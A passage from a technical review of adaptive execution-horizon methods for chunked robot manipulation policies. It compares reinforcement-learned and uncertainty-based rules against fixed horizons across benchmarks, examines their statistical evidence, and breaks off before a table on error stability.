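There is very little evidence on whether slowing down when uncertain helps. No published experiment appears to have slowed a current manipulation policy below its demonstrated speed because the policy's own uncertainty had risen. *RePace* (2026) compares six methods for speeding up robot policies, including its own, by the signals they use to set the speed. These include motion complexity, gripper movements and a user's request, but none of the six methods uses the policy's uncertainty while the robot is working. *TempoVLA* (2026), for instance, can slow down as well as speed up, but a user or a separate model decides when. *SpeedTuning* (2026) learns a speed multiplier by trial and error.

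Osa and Ota's experiment comes closest to testing whether slowing down when uncertain helps, although "slow" there means normal speed. They ran three two-armed tasks with 30 trials per method. All the versions in the table computed actions while the robot was moving and smoothed commands in the same way.

| Task | Always normal speed | Always skipping actions | Skipping when variance is low |
|---|---|---|---|
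| Handing over a box | 100%, 11.1 s | 86.7%, 7.2 s | 96.7%, 8.6 s |
| Stacking cases | 100%, 22.2 s | 100%, 12.9 s | 100%, 19.2 s |
| Storing pens | 70.0%, 38.6 s | 0% | 83.3%, 34.4 s |

On pen storage, constant skipping caused failures that the robot clearly avoided by returning to normal speed when its predictions disagreed. It succeeded 25 times, compared with 21 at constant normal speed, a difference that could be chance. Osa and Ota did not test a robot that skipped the same number of actions at random moments, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the variance signal and how much from skipping less often.

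## What does a rule trained on success and failure do differently?

Designers who start from a signal such as entropy have to decide what it means, and Guo's and Osa's groups decided differently. A robot can avoid this decision by trying many values of $h$, recording which trials succeed and learning which value works in which situation. Several methods from 2026 do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to collect more of a numerical reward, while keeping the base policy's weights fixed.

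PAV also learned from successes and failures, but it depended on a hand-set threshold. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a threshold because it compares values of $h$ directly.

### Putting a value on each execution horizon

*ExRL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network called a critic. At each query, the base policy predicts a chunk $A$. For every possible $h$, the critic uses the state $s$ and the chunk to estimate $Q(s,A,h)$, the total future reward if the robot executes the first $h$ actions and then continues under the same rule. The robot then executes the number of actions with the highest estimate. The method can learn from few trials because it only has to choose $h$, which has 50 possible values for a chunk of $H=50$ actions. With seven numbers per action, correcting the chunk itself would mean choosing 350 numbers.

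The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. After each executed chunk, training moves the critic's estimate toward the target

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i r_i+\gamma^h\max_{h'}Q(s',A',h').$$

The sum is the total of the rewards $r_i$ collected while the chunk ran. The second term is the best estimate at the next query, when the robot is in state $s'$ and has a new chunk $A'$. The discount $\gamma$, usually 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less, and its exponent is $h$ because $h$ steps have passed. Learning was worse when Luo and colleagues treated every decision as a single step.

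Suppose a chunk of 50 actions moves the gripper to a cube and then closes the gripper. If the robot executes all 50, it ends up holding the cube half the time. The critic's estimate is −40 with the cube in hand and −150 without it, an average of −95. If the robot stops after 10 actions, it gets a new image with the gripper above the cube, and the estimate there is −80.

| $h$ | Reward during the chunk | Discounted value afterward | Target |
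|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.9 | 0.970 × (−80) = −77.6 | −87.5 |
| 50 | −46.5 | 0.861 × (−95) = −81.7 | −128.2 |

The robot should look again after 10 actions. If the blind grasp worked more than about 93% of the time, $h=50$ would be better, because the benefit of the extra look would be smaller than its penalty.

Demonstrations can supply extra training data, because any recorded stretch of motion can serve as a chunk, and its first 5 or 20 actions as an example of execution with $h=5$ or $h=20$. *Receding-Horizon Execution for Action Chunking in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* trains a similar critic to score the opening parts of a chunk, but for policies that are trained by reinforcement learning.

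### Results on a real arm

Luo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$ and $H=50$. The table shows the number of successful trials for each task except parts organization, for which it shows the number of stages completed across 25 trials of five stages each.

| Execution | Stack cubes | Fold a T-shirt | Insert a plug | Organize parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h=1$ | 0/20 | 0/20 | 7/25 | 0/125 |
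| $h=10$ | 9/20 | 12/20 | 10/25 | 69/125 |
| $h=50$ | 1/20 | 11/20 | 0/25 | 46/125 |
| Learned $h$ | 17/20 | 17/20 | 22/25 | 104/125 |

The lead over $h=10$ is too large to be chance in stacking and the plug task, but the five extra successes in folding could be chance. The comparison included no fixed setting between 10 and 50.

Cube stacking took 43 training trials and ten minutes of robot time, and folding took 93 trials and 84 minutes. These times include pauses for queries but not resetting the scene or updating the critic. The plug task took 141 trials, and the parts task took 250. The success rate for stacking approached 100% during training but was 85% in the final test.

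Luo and colleagues found a flaw in the reward on their first two tasks, the plug and the parts. The reward counted only steps, although the robot also had to wait each time it queried the large policy. Early in training, it often chose short chunks, which require more queries. For stacking and folding, they therefore penalized elapsed time. If a query takes 0.2 seconds, for example, ten actions at 20 commands a second take 0.7 seconds, and the penalty rises from 10 units to 14, or by 40%. For fifty actions, it rises from 50 to 54, or by 8%.

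### The same lengths at the wrong moments

A learned rule might do well only because it produces a good mixture of long and short chunks. To test this, Luo and colleagues ran many simulated robots in parallel on Robomimic's Square task, which requires fitting a nut onto a peg. At each query, they randomly reassigned the chunk lengths $h$ that the critic had chosen among the robots. This kept the same mixture of lengths but no longer matched them to each robot's situation.

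Success fell by 58 percentage points with a diffusion policy (95% interval 38 to 79) and by 38 points with ACT (17 to 58). Both intervals are wide but far from zero. All these figures are multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only about 24 paired trials per policy. The tests of AAC and DUAC had no such control.

The result shows that timing matters, but not that uncertainty should determine it. Shuffling can assign a chunk length chosen for a robot moving through open air to one that is about to grasp an object, so it would also hurt a rule that used only the phase of the task. A stricter control would shuffle lengths only among robots in the same phase.

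Another experiment suggests that the critic learns more than the phase. On the can-moving task, success was around 30% when the critic received only the state and nearly 90% when it also received the predicted chunk. The phase is easy to infer from the state, which included the positions of the robot and the objects, so the chunk must have added other information, most likely about whether that particular plan was good.

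That still isn't a measure of the policy's uncertainty, because the critic receives a single chunk, not the spread among samples. The choice of $h$ also depends only on how the critic's estimates differ from one another. If the cube lies where no chunk will ever reach it, every $h$ leads to endless −1 rewards, which add up to −333 with $\gamma=0.997$. All 50 estimates are then equal, and the choice is arbitrary. An estimate that low would be a good reason to call for help, but ExRL doesn't use it that way.

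### Waiting for a better sample and making small corrections

In three simulated tasks, the learned $h$ was about half as long near an object or target as in free motion, and on the real plug it was about a quarter as long. The methods that use entropy, attention or planned speed produce a similar pattern. In the parts task, however, the robot executed fairly long chunks for much of the task, although it was picking and placing throughout.

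Luo and colleagues found two uses for short chunks on the Square task. In one trial, the robot hardly moved while it cut off one unsuitable chunk after another, then accepted a chunk with a useful grasp and lift. It was in effect drawing samples one at a time until it got a good one. If one chunk in ten is good, this takes ten queries on average, or half a second of motion at $h=1$ plus the time for the queries. Adding an option to reject a chunk without executing any of it ($h=0$) helped little.

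In another trial, the short chunks made small corrections that each brought the nut a little closer to the peg. Once the robot reached a position from which a long chunk could work, it executed one. So a small $h$ can mean that the robot needs either a different sample or a different position.

Waiting works only if the policy gives different chunks for nearly the same state. The ACT policies in these experiments did not sample, so a robot that stood still would get the same chunk again. On the Square task with $H=50$, the learned $h$ for ACT rose to about 14 during training. For four large policies on a LIBERO task, including $\pi_{0.5}$, it settled at 3 to 5. These policies were deliberately left unfinished. $\pi_{0.5}$ had received only 50 training updates on the task, and learning $h$ raised its success from nearly 0% to over 90% within 200,000 steps, or just under three hours of simulated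 motion. An unfinished policy may have good chunks among many bad ones, so a rule that rejects chunks can help it more.

### Other rewards, other rules

Three further methods differ from ExRL mainly in what they reward: DEHP (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*); the Bernoulli-Continuation Policy, or BCP (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Continue or Replan?*); and EQRL (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Elastic Queries Reinforcement Learning*).

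| Method | What it learns to choose | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| ExRL | $h$ | Finishing in fewer steps or less time |
| DEHP | $h$ | Success |
| BCP | $h$, from a short list | Success, with a bonus for fewer queries |
| EQRL | $h$, the number of generation steps and the starting noise | Success within a computing budget |

**DEHP** assigns a probability to each $h$ and draws one. Training makes a choice more likely if the robot ends up better off than expected:

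$$\delta=R+\gamma^h V(s')-V(s).$$

$R$ is the reward during the chunk, and $V(s)$ is the average outcome from state $s$ under the current rule. If the chance of success rises from 60% to 75% over a chunk, $\delta$ is positive, and the rule becomes more likely to choose that $h$ in similar situations.

The tests used simulated assembly tasks, and the table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Fixed $h$ | DEHP |
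|---|---|---|
| Three pegs in holes, no noise | 71.5 | 93.2 |
| Three pegs in holes, strongest noise | 37.7 | 61.4 |
| Attach a table leg | 70.3 | 95.2 |
| Assemble a round table, small changes in starting positions | 29.9 | 93.8 |
| Same, medium changes | 18.5 | 53.0 |
| Join a needle and a syringe in mid-air | 10.2 | 29.0 |

The fixed $h$ is the best one found for each task, except in the peg tests, which always use $h=6$. At the strongest noise, $h=2$ did better than $h=6$, so DEHP's lead there is somewhat overstated. For the tightest peg, with a clearance of 2 mm, DEHP often chose an $h$ near 1. Such short chunks did no harm, perhaps partly because the demonstrations came from a scripted controller, which doesn't hesitate at a drawer handle as people do. The policies received exact positions instead of images, and Zhao and colleagues did not test on a real robot.

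DEHP needs a lot of experience because its training algorithm, PPO, learns only from trials under the current rule and then discards them. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated environments in parallel. When Luo and colleagues trained their own PPO version on the can task, it still succeeded less than 40% of the time after about 40 million steps. ExRL, which reuses old trials, passed 90% within about 3 million steps. At 20 commands a second, 40 million steps take about 23 days of motion, and 3 million take about 42 hours.

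**BCP** chooses among lengths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50 actions by deciding at each length whether to continue to the next. If the probability of continuing is 0.9 every time, the robot has a 10% chance of stopping after 15 actions and a 48% chance of executing all 50. Neighboring lengths share most of their decisions, so what the network learns about one length also helps it with the next.

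For training, the robot repeats a task from the same start, seven times under the learned rule and once with $h=50$. A successful trial with $C$ queries earns

$$R=1+0.7\max(\eta,0)+0.3\min(\eta,0),\qquad \eta=\tanh\Big(\log\frac{C_{\text{fixed}}}{C}\Big),$$

and a failed one earns nothing. If the fixed setting needs six queries, a success with four earns 1.27 and a success with eight earns 0.92. Extra looks are therefore cheap if they make the difference between failure and success.

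Xu and colleagues argue that timing matters, based on an experiment in which $h$ is always 50 but the first chunk is shorter, which shifts all later queries. On 50 RoboTwin tasks, the best shift for each task gave an average success rate of 93.7% and the worst gave 82.5%. But these are the best and worst of 50 shifts per task. If each shift had 100 independent trials, like their other results on this benchmark, chance alone would produce a gap of about 11 points. The best shifts were also spread over the whole range without a clear pattern, as expected if the differences were due to chance. ExRL's shuffling test is much stronger evidence that timing matters.

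BCP's own results don't depend on this experiment. With LingBot-VLA, average success over the 50 tasks rose from 89.9% to 93.9%. The robot still executed 44 of 50 actions per query on average, so shortening a few chunks at the right moments appears to have been enough. On a real robot, success rose from 74% to 92% for grasping a slippery bottle and from 44% to 84% for hanging a mug on a rack. AAC reached 48% on the mug task. BCP never chose an $h$ below 30 in the real-robot trials.

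In a simulated mug-hanging task, learning $h$ alone raised success from 41% to 87%. Retraining the part of the network that generates actions, with $h$ fixed at 50, gave 79%. Without the bonus for fewer queries, BCP reached 83% and made 13.8 queries per trial instead of 10.2. With about 100 trials per version, only the gains over 41% are clearly beyond chance.

**EQRL** is the only one of the four that uses an explicit measure of uncertainty. It trains ten critics and treats the spread of their estimates as a sign of difficulty. It ranks each state's spread against those of other states and converts the rank into a score $u$ between −1 and 1. In the real-robot tests, the default was $h=20$ with ten generation steps. EQRL starts from $h=14$ with 13 generation steps for a difficult state with $u=0.6$, and from $h=26$ with seven for an easy state with $u=-0.6$. It then adds a learned correction.

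The spread among critics reflects how well they know the outcome, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty than the scatter of sampled actions is. But a rank is relative. About half of all states count as difficult even if the critics agree almost everywhere, and an unfamiliar scene that raises every score may change little once the statistics catch up. (For some tasks Wang and colleagues used the score without ranking it.)

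EQRL mainly saves computation. The paper compares it with a method that also learns the starting noise but keeps $h$ and the number of generation steps fixed. Over four real tasks, EQRL used 32% fewer generation steps per executed action and finished in 6.0 seconds instead of 7.2. Its average success rate was 83.8%, against 81.3% for the other method. Success was higher for pouring (75% against 55%) but five points lower for both handling a cucumber and a handover. If each task had 20 trials, as the round figures suggest, each five-point drop is a single trial.

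On one simulated task, a version that learned to stay within the budget without using the difficulty score did worse during training. This is some evidence that disagreement among critics is useful, but a test with shuffled scores would be more convincing.

### What the training costs

Every trial must be labeled a success or a failure. A simulator can do this automatically, but on Luo and colleagues' real arm an operator marked when a task or stage was complete. The robot also has to fail in order to learn, which is less acceptable when it handles glassware than when it handles cubes. However, nobody has to correct the robot's movements, and searching for a good fixed $h$ also takes labeled trials, potentially hundreds per task by Luo and colleagues' estimate.

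ExRL, DEHP and EQRL train a new rule for each task, so a hospital robot with 200 chores would need 200 rounds of training unless a rule carried over from one chore to another. None of the four papers tests its rule on a task left out of training. Wang and colleagues report that their learned schedules don't yet generalize well across substantially different skills.

BCP comes closest to such a test, with familiar tasks in altered scenes. After training in clean scenes, it gained 4.1 points on RoboTwin in randomized scenes, the same as in clean ones, but its gain on hanging a mug fell from 46 points to 26. On LIBERO-PRO, with objects moved by 14 to 28 cm, a rule trained on ordinary LIBERO raised the average success of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 30.9% to 37.7%. AAC, which needs no training, had reached 34.8% in Liang and colleagues' tests. With 500 trials per distance, BCP's lead over AAC would be borderline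 statistically significant. At 28 cm, the robot still failed in 83% of trials.

A learned $h$ cannot supply an action that the base policy never proposes. In simulation, Luo and colleagues loosened this limit by training the base policy on the robot's own successful trials, including motions joined from several shortened chunks. This improved results further, especially on a two-armed task and several tasks with a dexterous hand. However, it means the base policy no longer stays frozen, and they have not yet tried it on a real robot.

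## Do the gains hold against a well-chosen fixed horizon and in other groups' tests?

Research groups usually report an adaptive method's gain over the policy's default $h$, which is often the full chunk length. This can make the method look better than it is. On RoboCasa, AAC gained 2.3 points over the default of 16, but fixing $h$ at 8 gained 1.5.

A simple model from Wang and colleagues, who developed AutoHorizon, shows how large the effect can be. They assume that each switch between chunks costs $c$ and that executing $h$ actions open loop costs $kh\log h$. A task of $T$ steps then costs

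$$\mathcal L(h)=\Big(\frac{T}{h}-1\Big)c+kT\log h,$$

which is lowest at $h=c/k$. Suppose $c=1$, half of the steps are free motion with $k=1/30$, and the other half are near contact with $k=1/5$. A perfect adaptive rule executes 30 actions at a time in free motion and 5 near contact, and over a long task it costs 0.33 per step. The best single value, $h=9$, costs 0.37, and full chunks of 50 actions cost 0.48. The rule cuts the cost by 30% compared with full chunks, but by only 9% compared with $h=9$.

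An adaptive rule therefore needs to be compared with two fixed values of $h$. Comparing it with the best fixed $h$ for each task shows whether the rule is worth using when an engineer has time to search for that value. Comparing it with a fixed $h$ equal to the rule's average shows whether the timing of queries matters, because both robots then replan about equally often. In the example both values are about 9, but on real tasks they can differ widely.

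A poorly chosen $h$ can also make methods that don't adjust $h$ look better than they are. Li and colleagues tested DSRL, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise that a policy starts from, with $h$ fixed at 10. On a conveyor-belt task, DSRL raised average success from 48.9% to between 64% and 69%. The same policy reached 71.1% without DSRL when they set $h$ to 5.

### Why the best fixed h is hard to find

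Wang and colleagues' model has a single best $h$, but real tasks can have several good values far apart. When *PACE* tried every $h$ from 1 to 50 on a bell-pressing task, success peaked near $h=6$, fell almost 40 points by about $h=25$ and peaked again near $h=35$. Testing only a few values can easily miss such peaks.

The best fixed horizon also changes between copies of the same model. With GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO, Liang and colleagues found $h=16$ best on the Goal suite and $h=8$ best on the Long suite. Wang and colleagues found the reverse with a differently trained copy. On the conveyor belt, Li and colleagues found $h=5$ best after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and $h=15$ best after 5,000.

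The length of the chunks used in training also matters. On six RoboTwin tasks with $h=10$, *PACE* reports 57.2% success for policies trained to predict 10 actions and 77.9% for policies trained to predict 50. This gain is more than three times PACE's average gain from adapting $h$. Fifty actions last one second on RoboTwin, and Li and colleagues also found that chunks of about one second worked best on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan for an object that had since moved.

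A precise search for the best fixed $h$ is rarely practical on a real robot. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a setting with 60% success and one with 70% requires about 350 trials of each. An adaptive rule that matches the best fixed $h$ without a search is therefore useful even if it does no better.

### AAC on a moving belt

Li and colleagues tested AAC on a real arm that had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt carrying three cubes and put it in a bowl. The belt stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 cm/s, and the red cube was on the left, in the middle or on the right. They ran five trials of each combination of speed and position, for a total of 45 per setting. The policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned for 5,000 steps, with $H=20$, and it computed each new chunk while the robot executed the old one.

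AAC never beat the best fixed $h$, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts. The best fixed setting, $h=15$, succeeded in 30 of 45 trials. A test of this size can clearly distinguish two settings only if their success rates differ by at least about 20 percentage points, so AAC may still have a small benefit.

Li and colleagues conclude that entropy is the wrong trigger. Entropy is high when the scene is unfamiliar or when several actions are equally good, and they argue that a new image does not change the decision in either case. Entropy is low when the policy is confident, even if the cube is about to move away.

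The point about confident policies is convincing, because 20 samples based on the same still images can all target a position the cube is about to leave. The claim about unfamiliar scenes is too strong, since a new image can help an arm that has drifted only slightly from familiar situations. Their explanation is also about how high entropy is, whereas AAC's rule depends only on where entropy rises within a chunk.

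Sampling also delays the robot's response. With AAC, the first action of a new chunk arrived 0.285 seconds after the request, compared with 0.143 seconds without it. During that delay, the cube travels about 1.4 cm instead of 0.7 cm at 5 cm/s, and the robot executes almost six actions of the old chunk instead of three. If the robot makes one query at a time, it can't replan more often than about every six actions, even when the rule gives a smaller $h$.

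Li and colleagues did not test a fixed $h$ with the same added delay, so it is unclear how much harm the delay did. The delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AAC also failed when the belt was stationary and the cube stayed where the camera saw it. Another possible cause is that this policy barely moves the arm during the first steps of each chunk, so a robot that replans early sees almost the same scene and repeats the slow start. With $h=5$, successful trials averaged 15.1 seconds and 61 queries, versus 8.6 seconds and 12.1 queries with $h=15$.

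When AAC succeeded, it was faster. Its successful trials took 7.4 seconds on average, also with 12.1 queries, or about 12 actions per query. However, these averages cover only successful trials, so if AAC succeeded mainly on the slow belt, a different mix of conditions may explain some of the difference.

### Waiting and joining chunks

Policies that stopped for each query did far worse on the belt than methods that computed while moving. Li and colleagues ran the same policy both ways in simulation, on a task with a moving lemon. The gap widened as $h$ shrank, because each additional chunk adds a pause during which the lemon keeps moving. A rule that shortens chunks is therefore at a particular disadvantage on a robot that stops for each query.

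Smooth transitions also seemed to matter more than a fast response. ABPolicy, which joins chunks into a smooth curve, did best in the belt comparison. Real-time chunking did as well as FASTER, even though its first action took about 0.33 seconds to arrive on a separate placement task, compared with 0.10 seconds for FASTER. Li and colleagues explain that the arm has to jump when a new chunk starts far from the end of the old one, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of a faster response. But the belt comparison had only 20 trials per method, so the ranking is uncertain. AAC doesn't check whether a new chunk fits the old plan.

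### AAC in three other groups' tests

The table lists larger reruns of AAC and one rerun on a real robot, with success rates in percent. The intervals are calculated assuming independent trials, except for the 50 RoboTwin tasks, where the interval is based on the variation between tasks.

| Test | Trials per method | Best fixed $h$ tested | AAC | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
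| RoboCasa, Ben-Ami and colleagues | 2,400 | 51.8 ($h=25$) | 47.1 | −4.7 (−7.5 to −1.8) |
| Ten RoboTwin tasks, Xu and colleagues | 3,000 | 61.6 ($h=10$) | 57.0 | −4.6 (−7.1 to −2.1) |
| 50 RoboTwin tasks, *PACE* | 45,000 | 57.8 ($h=25$) | 59.1 | +1.3 (−0.6 to +3.2) |
| Real two-armed robot, Xu and colleagues | 60 | 52 | 18 | −33 (−49 to −17) |

AAC did worse than the best fixed setting in three of the four tests, by more than chance would explain. The groups that ran these tests were all presenting competing methods, so they had little reason to tune AAC carefully. *PACE* also had to adapt AAC from gripper movements to the joint positions of two arms.

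The RoboCasa rerun used $\pi_{0.5}$, whereas Liang and colleagues had used GR00T N1.5. The full results also include DUAC, which measures uncertainty around a single chunk.

| Method | Success | Average $h$ | Queries per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $h=25$ | 51.8% | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| Fixed $h=50$ | 49.8% | 50.0 | 9.7 |
| AutoHorizon | 49.2% | 35.0 | 13.8 |
| AAC | 47.1% | 26.8 | 18.4 |
| DUAC | 52.3% | 29.6 | 16.2 |

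AAC scored 4.7 points lower than the fixed $h$ of 25. Both made almost the same number of queries, so the loss came from when AAC replanned rather than how often. The gap was largest on picking and placing, where AAC succeeded in 51.2% of trials, compared with 58.8% for $h=25$.

DUAC's half-point lead over $h=25$ could easily be chance, but its 5.2-point lead over AAC is too large to be chance. A fifth of the lead over AAC comes from one task, opening a double door, where DUAC succeeded in 62 of 100 trials and AAC in 36. Ben-Ami and colleagues suggest that AAC replans needlessly when there are several valid strategies. But the two methods did almost equally well at closing a double door, with success rates of 37% and 35%.

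Three of the 50 RoboTwin tasks account for nearly all of AAC's 1.3-point lead over $h=25$: opening a microwave, pressing an alarm clock and pressing a bell. Overall, AAC did better than $h=25$ on 26 tasks and worse on 24. On each of the three, $h=25$ is a poor choice and another fixed setting beat AAC. For the microwave, $h=50$ reached 60.3%, compared with 52.4% for AAC. With $h=5$, success was 92.4% on the alarm clock, compared with 86.7% for AAC, and 97.8% on the bell, compared with 64.3%.

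Choosing the best of just three fixed horizons (5, 25 and 50) for each task in hindsight would give an average of 62.6%, 3.5 points above AAC. PACE still scores higher, at 64.2%, but its lead is 1.6 points (with an interval from about −0.2 to 3.4), down from 6.4 points over using $h=25$ for every task. That is a good result for a method that needs demonstrations but no success labels.

### Controls for PACE and AutoHorizon

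*PACE* reports both kinds of control on six RoboTwin tasks. Success rates are in percent, and the fixed values of $h$ are in brackets.

| Task | PACE's average $h$ | Fixed $h$ nearest that average | Best of 50 fixed settings | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick two bottles | 25.5 | 46.7 (26) | 56.7 (14) | 48.2 |
| Grab a roller | 28.9 | 96.0 (29) | 97.7 (7, 9 or 32) | 98.6 |
| Place one object beside another | 23.8 | 44.0 (24) | 53.3 (11) | 54.6 |
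| Empty a bin | 22.7 | 88.7 (23) | 90.3 (37) | 93.0 |
| Put bottles in a dustbin | 22.3 | 87.0 (22) | 88.7 (18) | 88.9 |
| Stack two bowls | 19.7 | 88.3 (20) | 95.3 (8) | 95.6 |

PACE scored higher than the matched setting on all six tasks. It led by 10.6 points on placing one object beside another and by 7.2 on stacking bowls, both clearly more than chance would produce. The leads on the roller and the bin are borderline, and the other two could be due to chance.

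However, the fixed settings used one random seed, while PACE used three. *PACE* reports that its method scored 43.7% on that one seed for picking two bottles, below the matched setting's 46.7%. In the comparison over all 50 tasks, every method used the same three seeds. PACE's average $h$ there was 24.3, close to the fixed value of 25, so its 6.4-point lead is further evidence that something other than the number of queries helped. Part of the lead could come from using different average lengths on different tasks rather than from good timing within each trial.

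PACE's advantage disappears against the best fixed settings, which average 80.3% over the six tasks, compared with 79.8% for PACE. The fixed average is somewhat too high because it uses the best of 50 noisy results. If every setting had a true success rate of 50% and was tested in 300 trials, the best of 50 would typically score about 6 points too high. On picking two bottles, the fixed setting $h=14$ led PACE by 8.5 points over all seeds and by 13 on the shared seed. Luck may explain some of this gap but probably not all of it.

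Wang and colleagues compared AutoHorizon with fixed horizons just below and just above its average $h$ on each LIBERO suite. AutoHorizon averaged 95.3% success, the shorter horizons 93.7% and the longer ones 94.5%. The lead over the longer horizons is small enough to be chance. On the Long suite, $h=14$ and $h=15$ differed by 2.8 points, so such comparisons are noisy even with 750 trials per setting.

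Wang and colleagues also built a rule in which the robot draws four chunks, stops at the first step where their variance exceeds a threshold, and executes the average of the four. With the best of four thresholds, it reached 87.8% on LIBERO, only 2.4 points above choosing $h$ at random (85.4%). On Long it did worse than random, at 79.2% against 83.3%. These results are weak evidence about AAC, because AAC executes one of its samples instead of an average.

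### A learned h against every fixed one

Luo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a varying $h$ can beat any fixed one. They compared ExRL, their method for learning $h$ from success and failure, with AAC, a random $h$ and the best fixed $h$ from a sweep. On Robomimic's tool-hanging task with a diffusion policy, ExRL succeeded in over 90% of trials, while the baselines succeeded in about 20% or fewer.

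The comparison favors ExRL, because AAC received no training on the task. Luo and colleagues also chose base policies with plenty of room to improve. But the gap shows that the policy's chunks contained enough good actions to complete the task, and that neither a constant length nor an entropy-based rule could exploit them. Shuffling ExRL's lengths among robots also caused large losses, which supports the same conclusion.

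### Gains under moderate distribution shift

Rules based on uncertainty help most when a scene is unfamiliar but the policy still often succeeds. On LIBERO-PRO with $\pi_{0.5}$, AAC and DUAC gained about 2 to 5 points over the fixed settings when the object had moved by 14 or 21 cm, but at most 0.5 points at 7 cm and 2.3 at 28 cm. At 14 and 21 cm, AAC's gain averages 3.8 points over the tests by Ben-Ami and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, with an interval from about 0.7 to 6.8 if each result comes from 500 independent trials. This pattern is plausible because there are few failures left to prevent at 7 cm, and at 28 cm the policy seldom produces a chunk that reaches the object. In between, the arm often comes close, and a new image at the right moment can help it succeed.

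The evidence for gains is weaker on LIBERO-Plus. In Ben-Ami and colleagues' tests, moving the camera reduced success with a fixed horizon of $h=10$ to 60.7%, and AAC and DUAC scored 2.6 and 3.2 points higher. When the robot started from a different position, they scored 2.3 and 1.5 points lower than the fixed horizon. Averaged over all seven kinds of change, the fixed horizon scored 84.7%, AAC 84.6% and DUAC 85.1%, so neither method had a clear overall advantage.

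Even the gains at 14 and 21 cm may come from replanning more often rather than from good timing, since neither group tested a fixed $h$ that resulted in as many queries on these scenes.

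## Does replanning correct errors or only postpone the failure?

With the object moved by 14 cm, AAC and DUAC still failed in about 42% of trials. Replanning only postponed the failure in those trials, though the success rates don't show how they ended. The robot may have made the same mistake a few seconds later, or it may have kept replanning without progress until time ran out.

Suppose a robot has 300 steps to put a mug on a shelf. A fixed $h$ and two adaptive rules, A and B, each give 60 successes in 100 trials.

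| Number of trials in which | Fixed $h$ | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot succeeds by step 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| it knocks the mug off the table by step 150 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| it knocks the mug off the table by step 300 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| it is still trying at step 300 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| it would succeed by step 600 | 60 | 60 | 85 |

Rule A only delays the accident, while Rule B avoids it, and with more time the robot would finish 25 of the 40 remaining tasks. All three have the same success rate at 300 steps.

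### Measurements that could tell the difference

The simplest remedy is a longer time limit, which separates rule B from rule A. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies for Robomimic's Square task on 100 demonstrations from either experienced or inexperienced operators. Within the usual 25 seconds, policies trained on experienced operators' demonstrations succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 35% for those trained on inexperienced operators' demonstrations. Within 100 seconds, the rates were 57% and 52%, so most of the original gap came from trials that succeeded after the usual limit. On the can-moving task, the extra time closed much less of the gap. The experiment did not vary $h$, but frequent replanning can delay a robot in a similar way.

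A curve of success against time contains more information than any single limit. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, uses such curves to compare four policies on a real arm that moves objects between bins. Let $T$ be the time that one operation takes. The curve is

$$F(t)=P(T\le t).$$

If the robot loses an item outside the workspace or triggers a safety stop, $T$ is infinite, and the curve levels off below 100%. If time runs out while the robot is still working, we know only that $T$ exceeds the time observed. In the mug example, the curve for rule A levels off at 60%, while the curve for rule B ends at 60% because observation stopped there.

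Success curves still can't distinguish rule A from the fixed $h$, because both level off at 60%. Telling them apart requires plotting failures against time, so someone has to define when a failure occurs, such as when the mug leaves the table. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) avoids this by defining failure as not finishing within the time limit. That definition applies to any task, but it doesn't distinguish a broken mug from an arm that was too slow. A search for time-to-failure curves in work on adaptive chunk lengths found none.

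Paired runs give the most direct evidence. A simulator puts two copies of the robot in the same state, and one continues its chunk while the other replans. Repeating this from many states shows how often replanning turns a failure into a success and how often it does the reverse. Average success rates show only the net effect. In one paired benchmark that changed the robot's surroundings, the change made a policy fail in 135 cases and succeed in 51 others. The averages would have shown only a net loss of 84 successes.

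*FlexiWorld* (2026) reports both outcomes for a planner that uses a world model. In one run, the robot succeeds after looking again and replanning, and in another, both the first and second plans fail. These runs are the first recorded examples of each outcome, so they don't show how common either is.

### Do small errors shrink when the policy looks again?

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) used paired runs to measure what happens to an error after it occurs. It covers twelve simulated tasks, four each from Robomimic, RoboCasa and MimicGen. In MimicGen, a program adapts human demonstrations to new object positions.

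1. The simulator starts two copies of the robot in the same state.
2. In one copy, random noise shifts the first action. The noise is about as large as the trained policy's typical prediction error.
3. For blind execution, both copies then carry out the same remaining actions. For replanning, the policy chooses a new action at every step in both copies, using the same random draws, so that differences between samples don't distort the comparison.
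4. A program tracks the distance between the copies and repeats the measurement with eight different disturbances.

If $y_j$ is the undisturbed state after $j$ steps and $y_j^{(n)}$ the state after disturbance $n$, the program fits

$$\log\|y_j-y_j^{(n)}\|\approx \alpha_n+\lambda_n j.$$

The constant $\alpha_n$ absorbs the initial size of the deviation, and $\lambda_n$ is its growth rate. A positive rate means that the copies move apart, and a negative one that they come together. Goyal averages the eight rates to get $\bar\lambda$ and calls a state unstable if the deviation clearly grows and stable if it clearly shrinks. "Clearly" means that

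$$|\bar\lambda|\ge\frac{\ln 2}{K}\qquad\text{and}\qquad |\bar\lambda|\ge 2.365\,\mathrm{SE},$$

where $K$ is the number of steps in the measurement and SE is the standard error of the average. The fitted trend must therefore at least double or halve the deviation over the window, and its direction must be statistically clear. All other states fall into a "deadband". This label doesn't mean that the error stays constant, since a deviation that grows by 90% over the window also receives it.

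Deviations rarely shrank under blind execution. The table gives the percentages of demonstration states for four of the tasks and two windows.

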